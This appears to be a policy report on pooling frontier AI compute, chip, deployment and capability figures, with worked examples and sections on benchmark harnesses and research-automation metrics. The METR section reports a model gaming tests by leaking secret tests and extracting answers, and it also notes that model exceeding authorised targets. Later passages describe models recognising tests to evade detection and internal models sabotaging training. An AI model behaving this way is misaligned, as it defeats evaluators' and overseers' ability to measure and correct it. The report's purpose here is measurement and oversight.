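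The omission can be much larger. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and 10¹¹ to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were tailored to the model's current state and would lose much of their value for training another. The Commission's general rule also supports counting both, although its guidance lets developers leave out the compute used to train a separate scoring model. A reporting body should count the attempts, the scoring and the updates as training compute. It should also list the attempts separately, so that nobody counts them again under inference.

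Sources disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible. It includes samples that the developer rejects, so if a company generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding generation, arguing that the data can be reused for other models and that an auditor may struggle to tell which model produced them, or whether a model did. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

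For a pooled report, the Commission's rule is the better starting point, but it needs two changes. A developer can lower its figure by publishing its data, so the body should count data that a member generated itself even if it is public. The rule also inflates industry totals. If Larkfield uses 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a dataset and trains three models on it, each model's figure correctly includes that 10²⁵, but adding the three figures counts it three times. The return should identify the dataset so that the body can count its compute only once in the total. Data bought from another company is still a problem, because the buyer may know only how many tokens it received, not how much compute was used to generate them.

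In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Suppose Fenwick uses F-2 to teach a model with 10¹⁰ parameters, and F-2 processes each of the student's 10¹³ training tokens to produce outputs for the student to imitate. Training the student takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher's forward passes take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over three times as much. Adding F-2's own training brings the total to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 28 times the figure for training the student alone.

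The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Its rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the forward passes, and Erben and colleagues would include them as well, so 2.6 × 10²⁴ is the most defensible figure for the student. It is still a poor guide to the student's abilities, which depend a good deal on the compute used to train F-2. Naming the teacher in the return would at least warn readers of this. When the teacher is a rival's product, accessed over the internet, the student's developer can't calculate the compute used in the forward passes and should report the number of tokens instead.

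The last case is a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Say a start-up takes the finished F-2, which Fenwick has released for anyone to modify, and trains it for another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For F-2 a third is about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the start-up would count as a provider. If it didn't know F-2's training compute and couldn't estimate it, it would use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, because F-2 is above the systemic-risk threshold.

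SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the bill would have covered the fine-tuning of models already within its scope if the work used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Those tests determine who has legal duties, but not how to add up compute across the industry. The start-up's model took about 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including 1.45 × 10²⁵ that Fenwick has already reported. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately in its database. A reporting body could do the same, with one entry for new compute and one for inherited compute, and count only the new compute in the industry total.

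Developers also need an explicit rule for counting compute when they combine existing models. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP and trains the result further, the Forum and the Commission would both count at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. If developers listed the inherited amounts separately, readers could work out either figure.

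### Why a correct figure can still mislead

Even if every developer followed these rules perfectly, their figures would be only a rough guide to what the models could do. Across 231 language models in Epoch AI data that Erben and colleagues reproduce, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Training compute is much more loosely linked to performance on any particular task.

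Better methods weaken the link between training compute and capability over time. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of compute, and it rises as they improve their data, model designs and training techniques. Nobody knows precisely how fast it rises at the frontier. Erben and colleagues point out that the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive at that scale and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. But even a moderate rate would matter. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer working under a constant cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could after three years build a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, while its reports showed no growth in compute.

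Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

Part of the reason is that training after the main run can have effects out of proportion to the compute it uses. Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, went through a stage of learning from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute for the original training, and helped to raise the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, a modest gain that would not show up in a compute return. In another experiment, fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute. Erben and colleagues take the Tülu scores from a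 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues and the mathematics result from a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Erdil that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning.

Some models do better on tests when they use more computing time to answer each question, so the same training compute figure can correspond to a range of scores.

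Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should be used as a filter to trigger closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk. Pooled figures call for the same caution. They are a poor basis for saying which of two similar developers is ahead, but a reasonable guide to how much companies are investing. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, even as methods improved, because developers put their efficiency gains into larger models.

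### What a compute return should contain

A reporting body could avoid most of these disputes by collecting the components of each total, since it could then recalculate the total under a different rule. Fenwick's return for F-2 might look like this:

| Field | Fenwick's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and status | F-2, released; training began and ended on stated dates |
| Main training run | 10¹¹ active parameters, 2 × 10¹³ tokens: 1.20 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
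| Later training | 0.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with fine-tuning, attempts, scoring and weight updates listed separately |
| Generated data | None (otherwise the compute, the tokens and a dataset identifier) |
| Inherited compute | None (otherwise the source model and its figure, if known) |
| Teacher models | None |
| Counted total | 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Work outside the total | Recomputation, 0.40 × 10²⁵; abandoned branch, 0.22 × 10²⁵ |
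| Chip record | 20,000 chips for 30 days; 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second; 40% utilisation, all operations included: 2.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Difference left unexplained | Less than 1% |
| Method | Version of the counting rules, assumptions and error range |

Most of this overlaps with the documentation that Erben and colleagues want developers to keep for regulators: the chips assigned to each training stage, utilisation rates, training time, the model's specifications and the assumptions behind the estimate. The parameter and token counts are the most sensitive entries. Fenwick could keep them in its own files, where an auditor could inspect them, and send the body only the number of operations for each stage.

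The rules have a version number because they will change as training methods do. After each change, developers should report one year's figures under both the old and new rules. If a new rule on generated data raises a model's total from 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵, the body can then publish the 20% increase as a change in counting and exclude it from the growth rate.

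## Counting computing capacity and deployment

Larkfield's training return for L-4 covers only a small part of the company's computing capacity. The main run used 100,000 of its 600,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. At the same 40% utilisation, all 600,000 could have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, more than four times L-4's total. The return wouldn't show whether the other chips ran experiments, served customers or sat idle.

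The division matters because a company can reassign its chips. Larkfield could move 100,000 of them from serving customers to research long before any new model appeared in a training return. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on each training run would not prevent this, and would still let the company run a hundred experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Experiments can use more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

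Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free users cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use, up from about 50% a year earlier. The filing doesn't separate those three uses. Shares of spending are also an imperfect guide to shares of chips, because short-term capacity costs more per unit than capacity under long contracts.

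### How outsiders estimate the stock

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) adds up different chips by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ per second. A Google TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents and an Nvidia GB200 to about 2.5. Larkfield's 600,000 H100-equivalents could therefore consist of 200,000 H100s, 130,000 TPUv7s and 40,000 GB200s. This measure differs from the 16-bit rate used earlier for L-4.

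Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from whatever evidence is available for each company. It gives every uncertain input a range, samples from those ranges many times, and reports the median result with the interval that contains the middle 90% of results.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
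|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked estimate of its power, made by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company filings and analysis of its data centres |

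OpenAI is the only one of the five to have directly disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to the figures covering only computing equipment, not cooling and other overheads. It also assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to half a year. The mix matters because, by Epoch AI's power figures, a gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million.

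As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chips from its reported cloud spending. This gave 506,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, compared with 384,000 and 1.74 million from power. The two estimates for each year are within the error ranges, but the difference in growth matters for forecasting. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power estimates and 3.2-fold by the spending estimates.

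The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. The 1.4 gigawatts comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Anthropic's S-1 has since put its 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That figure is within the margin Epoch AI had allowed, but the 400-page prospectus doesn't give capacity in gigawatts or break it down by type of chip, so how much computing capacity the company has remains uncertain.

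### Why Google and Meta are hardest

Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, and outsiders can estimate that stock fairly well. It is harder to estimate how much of it goes to Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google has disclosed that about half of its computing for machine learning serves its cloud business. But that half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's model, and the other half includes advertising and other work unrelated to the lab. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. Each guess has a wide range, and the overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

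A similar problem arises with Meta, which uses many of its chips for recommender systems that choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses between 33% and 80% of the company's working chips, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

Insiders could replace these guesses with records, which would probably settle whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute in 2025. They would still need a definition of frontier AI compute. Google's engineers may know how many chips are used to generate the AI summaries in its search results, but not whether a reporting body wants to count those chips. Epoch AI admits that it has no firm definition either. The body should ask parent companies to report their whole working stock of chips and how its capacity is divided among final training runs, experiments, internal use, customers' use, other business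 and idle time. Readers who prefer a narrower definition could then leave out a category.

A return should also separate working chips from purchased ones. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6 million. Even if all five filed perfect returns, a pooled report would probably miss more than half of the world's AI computing.

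Reports of planned capacity would also be useful. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for the company's plans, while Tom's Hardware gets about $800 billion by adding up the named deals, some at their maximum value and some at its own estimates. The S-1 leaves the total blank. A schedule of the chips each company expects to receive would be more useful to forecasters than either total.

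### Users, revenue, tokens or compute

User counts are the easiest deployment figures to understand, but they don't show how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who has several AI agents working all day.

Revenue depends on prices and accounting as well as usage. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, so judging usage by revenue would probably have overstated its growth. Companies also book the same kind of sale differently. If a customer paid a cloud company $100 to use a Claude model, Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI would have recorded $20 for a similar sale by Microsoft. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI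 would record nothing.

Token totals seem closer to a physical measure, but they don't measure computing effort unless readers know which models processed the tokens. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion tokens a minute through its model APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The newer rate is about 9.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens in 30 days. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports more than 3.2 × 10¹⁵ a month across all of Google's AI products. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort, not practical value, but even that may be too generous without information about the models.

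Take Fenwick's F-2, with 10¹¹ active parameters. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, 10¹⁵ tokens a month require

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Each month of use therefore takes about 14 times as much compute as F-2's training. If Fenwick moves all its customers to the distilled model with 10¹⁰ parameters, the same tokens take a tenth of the compute. If customers then double their use, Fenwick will report 100% growth in tokens while its compute for customers falls by 80%. Token counts are also hard to compare between companies, because each developer's models split text into tokens differently, and some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

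The shortcut ignores the length of the text a model is working with. Suppose an AI agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier work in its memory and has to process 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes an Epoch AI index of chips' capacity to run agents that uses these proportions. A conventional model of F-2's size might have 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide. Relating one new token to all the earlier ones would take about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, on top of the 2 × 10¹¹ that the shortcut counts for that token. (Many newer designs need fewer operations for this step.) A developer that applied the shortcut to the 1,000 new tokens would report about a fifth of the real compute. If it also counted the 262,000 tokens already in memory, it would report about 50 times too much.

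The shortcut also doesn't show how many chips the work needs, because that depends on utilisation. At the 40% utilisation of a training run, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month would need about 190,000 H100s. Chips that produce output often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and at 10% utilisation the same work would need about 770,000.

For the same reason, H100-equivalents are a better unit for training than for deployment. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares two measures of the chips sold worldwide. Their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, but their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer Nvidia chips handle this work much better. The second measure is rough too. When Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput.

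A reporting body should make chip-hours, broken down by chip type, its main unit for deployment. Developers can take these figures from their own records without estimating them from tokens. They should also report tokens for each model, with new input, reused input and output on separate lines. Revenue and user numbers can stay optional.

None of these units shows what people use AI for. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that policymakers need that information to judge which harms are actually happening. It proposes that companies publish summary statistics on uses such as health care and education. These statistics would be useful, but companies would have to analyse private conversations to produce them, which they don't need to do to count chip-hours.

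### Use inside the company

Outsiders see much less of a developer's own use of its models. This use produces no sales, and Anthropic's accounts combine its cost with that of training and research. Internal use may also be growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, refers to OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recommendations. They cover any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Most earlier definitions of internal deployment included only models that nobody outside the company could use. The new definition includes L-4 when Larkfield's engineers use it to write training code, even though the public can use it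 too.

The recommended disclosures fall into four groups:

- Capabilities: how the internal models relate to public ones, their scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, any large differences in ability, and their share of the company's internal inference.
- Usage: the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
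- Safety measures: monitoring and other controls, how the developer has tried to defeat them, and the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: forbidden uses, who has access, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond.

Their main reason is that internal models can do damage that outsiders would not anticipate. If L-5 were misaligned or had been tampered with, it could plant flaws in Larkfield's code or corrupt its successor's training data. An outsider who knew that L-5 worked on the training process for hours at a time with little review could at least judge how serious such a failure might be. Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to improve companies' precautions. They cite an employee of the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

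They take the risks to developers seriously. Compute shares could reveal a company's research strategy, or reveal a new training run to rivals long before release. Rivals that saw a large shift towards internal use might speed up their own research, which is the danger the race models describe. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, and evidence of weak oversight could embarrass the company. They also share Mulani and Whittlestone's worry that fear of disclosure could discourage a company from examining itself.

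Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this by publishing only general summaries, delaying some facts, and giving sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. These measures protect trade secrets better than they prevent embarrassment, since a regulator may also find the practices inadequate. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but argue that a company benefits from finding its weaknesses early.

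One proposal sets four priorities for developers unwilling to disclose everything: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, differences in capability from public models, safety measures, and human review of changes to the training process. These do not include the share of internal inference, so a reporting body that wants compute figures would have to ask for more than this minimum.

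It would also need a better measure. Suppose L-5 uses 150,000 H100-equivalents and Larkfield's other internal inference uses 50,000, so L-5's share is 75%. If both amounts double, the share stays at 75% even though internal use has grown by 200,000 H100-equivalents. The paper's definition also includes public models that do privileged tasks, but its explanation of the share contrasts internal models with public ones, so it is unclear where L-4 belongs. The body could avoid both problems by asking for chip-hours of internal inference, broken down once by whether the model is public and again by task.

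Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Early warning would depend on the second condition, but they acknowledge that it relies on developers monitoring themselves and that nobody has yet defined a significant change.

### Counting rented chips once

Company figures are harder to add up when one company uses another's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, which also develop models. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, and was renting at least 280,000 of them to Anthropic. If SpaceX reported everything it owned and Anthropic reported everything it used, those 280,000 would be counted twice. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google starting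 in October, while Google rents chips to Anthropic.

Epoch AI avoids the problem by keeping separate datasets. Its *AI Chip Owners* dataset assigns each chip to the company that owns it, while the estimates in the table above assign it to the developer that uses it. A reporting body could also publish both counts, as long as it did not combine them in one total.

Even counting by user leaves one difficult case, in which a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts in this case. Anthropic pays for this computing, so the estimate for Anthropic includes it. OpenAI has not paid for the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, so the estimate for OpenAI probably excludes it, although this computing could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. The two medians in the table are therefore not fully comparable.

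A workable rule assigns each chip-hour to the company that decides what the chip does during that hour. A tenant with exclusive use of some chips reports them, even when they are idle, and the owner subtracts them from its own count. When a cloud company runs someone else's model for its own customers, it reports those hours on a separate line and names the developer. Suppose Northgate, a cloud company, owns 1 million H100-equivalents. It rents 400,000 of them to Larkfield, which owns another 200,000. Northgate uses 100,000 of its remaining chips to offer L-4 to its own customers.

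| | If each reports everything connected with it | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate, own use | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Larkfield | 700,000 | 600,000 |
| L-4 run by Northgate for its customers | Included in both figures above | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,700,000 | 1,200,000 |

Each return would list the chips a company rents from or to others, with each counterparty's name, the site and the dates. The body could then match Northgate's entry with Larkfield's and query any difference. Counting chip-hours works better than counting chips on the last day of the quarter, because a lease that began the day before would look like three months of use. Companies should list tokens in the same way, so that the text L-4 produces for Northgate's customers is not counted twice.

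If Larkfield were not a member, Northgate would subtract 400,000 chips that nobody else reported, and the industry total would fall even though every chip was still running. The body should show chips rented to non-members on a separate line. Otherwise, a member could remove chips from the total by leasing them to a company that doesn't report.

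## Comparing capabilities and the automation of research

A reporting body can add two companies' chip-hours once both count them the same way. Test scores are harder to combine because each score depends on how the model was tested. Suppose Larkfield reports that L-4 solved 85% of a set of programming problems, and Fenwick reports 60% for F-2. If Larkfield gave its model ten attempts at each problem and Fenwick allowed only one, F-2 may well be the better programmer. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

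The body would have to settle the number of attempts and several other conditions before it combined any results:

| Condition | How it can change the result | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Some selections are easier, and a model may have seen public tasks in training | One private set with a version number |
| Harness | Better memory or tools can raise the score | A common harness, with results from the developer's own listed separately |
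| Compute budget | A model may do better with more time to reason | A stated reasoning setting and a limit on tokens |
| Attempts | Several tries give more chances to succeed | Success rate per attempt |
| Scoring | Testers may treat rule-breaking as success or failure | Separate counts of honest successes, failures and rule-breaking |
| Safeguards | A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do | Tests of dangerous abilities with safeguards on and off |
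| Stage of training | Later training can add abilities | A named version of the model, with the date and training compute so far |

### One model, two scores on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it.

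ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model has to rely on notes that it chooses to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four (with costs to the nearest $1,000):

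| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the harness accounts for 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Using money as the only limit on compute is risky, because a $30,000 cap would have ruled out every Standard run except the one at max effort.

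OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already criticised the official harness for discarding the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI wants testers to use these settings because they match its products. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It now publishes both results with labels.

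A reporting body should do the same, and use the Standard score of 62.7% to compare developers or track progress over time. The 99.9% is more useful for early warning, since it is closer to what the model can do with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That makes Astra's score almost 13 times Sol's, but the ratio is about eight when both scores come from the standard harness.

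### Scoring a model that cheats

The evaluation group METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated too much for METR to measure it. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for eight hours.

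METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

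| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if METR discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Differences of this size on the longest tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

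The lowest estimate describes what Sol achieved within the rules. It could understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some tasks within the rules if it had not found a shortcut. The highest estimate gives full credit for finding shortcuts, which may be a real skill but isn't the one the tasks were designed to measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

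A reporting rule should keep METR's usual treatment for the main series and require the counts of honest successes, cheats and failures for each task. When the treatments give results this far apart, the body should publish the range and leave the model out of any average. If Fenwick's model had a horizon of 12 hours, averaging it with 270 hours would give 141 hours, which is far from either model's horizon. Every model also has to get the same instructions, because METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

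OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. Results from the two versions need separate labels. OpenAI specifies "without production safeguards" when it reports that, in another test, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases.

### Ceilings, test recognition and unreleased models

A test no longer distinguishes the best models once they get nearly everything right. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Stanford HAI (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were reaching their limits within months. If L-4 and F-2 both score 99%, one could still be far better at harder problems. An industry average based on such a test would also level off while the models kept improving, which readers might mistake for a slowdown.

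Ratings based on human preferences have no such ceiling, but they may not separate the leaders much either. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's top model scored 1,503 and OpenAI's scored 1,481 on the Arena leaderboard, which uses a chess-style rating system. Under the standard Elo formula, a 22-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

Open-ended tasks stay useful as tests for longer. For example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so developers would all have to start from the same code for their results to be comparable. When the body replaces a test, it should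 run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, as it would after changing the rules for counting compute.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and warned that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean models had learned to evade detection. If L-5 broke rules in 2% of the tests it recognised and 10% of the others, and it recognised 80% of tests, its reported rate would be 3.6%. If a later version recognised 95%, the rate would fall to 2.4%, although the model would behave no better in either situation. Developers should therefore report how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, along with incidents from its real work. Neither figure is complete, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

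Tests at release would miss internal models such as L-5, so these need their own entries. A developer could submit its most capable internal model each quarter, and test any new model before using it to develop a successor. The body should keep results for a half-trained L-5 separate from those for a finished F-2. It could keep one series for finished models and another for models still in training, and restrict access to the second.

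### Fourteen measures of research automation

Even a good test of research skills only indicates how much of a company's research AI systems could do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how much of it AI systems actually do, how this affects the pace of AI progress and whether human oversight keeps up. It also rates how sensitive each metric would be for the company.

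| Metric | What the company has to do | Sensitivity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on research tasks | Run benchmarks | Low | The tasks are tidier than real research |
| 2. Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Recruit skilled people and match the tasks | Low to moderate | Participants differ from trial to trial |
| 3. Simulated sabotage | Copy its research systems and tell a model to subvert them | Low to moderate | The model might not try this unprompted |
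| 4. Misalignment tests | Run tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Low to moderate | Models may recognise the tests |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed score | Compare models, perhaps training extra ones | Low to moderate | The cause of a gain is unclear |
| 6. Staff survey on productivity | Question researchers regularly | Low | Answers are subjective |
| 7. AI's role in major decisions | Define the decisions and survey those involved | High | Staff may understate AI's role |
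| 8. Researchers' use of time | Install tracking software and address privacy | Low to moderate | Time is a poor measure of output |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Label the work and track reviews and later faults | Moderate to high | Companies define defects differently |
| 10. Real attempts at subversion | Monitor AI systems at work | Moderate to high | Some attempts go undetected |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Compile personnel records | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for many reasons |
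| 12. Division of compute | Classify every workload | High | Companies use different categories |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Separate its costs | Moderate | Large training runs also raise it |
| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | List permissions across teams | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from policy |

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, possibly as industry totals. Metrics 12 and 13 suit a pooled report best because they are based on amounts of compute and money, which the body can add up. A count of subversion attempts is riskier to pool. If Larkfield monitors all its agents and finds 40 attempts, while Fenwick monitors a tenth of its own and finds five, Fenwick may have the more serious problem.

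Even compute's share of research spending can rise without any increase in automation. If Larkfield spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, compute makes up 80% of the total. Another $8 billion for a larger training run would raise the share to 89%. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing this metric with how the company divides its compute, which would show whether the extra money went to training or to AI agents.

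Staff surveys are easy to run but provide weak evidence of actual research speed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated that the AI model Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR (2026) had similar reservations about a survey in the company's February risk report.

The most difficult limitation is that progress may not rise in proportion to automation. If AI systems finish nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project still takes a tenth of its original time, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Automating the last tenth would add only ten percentage points to a measure of automated work but would remove that cap, leaving compute as the likely constraint. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their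 metrics record automation only after it has happened, so a body that wants early warning would have to combine them with tests of new models.

### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't combine

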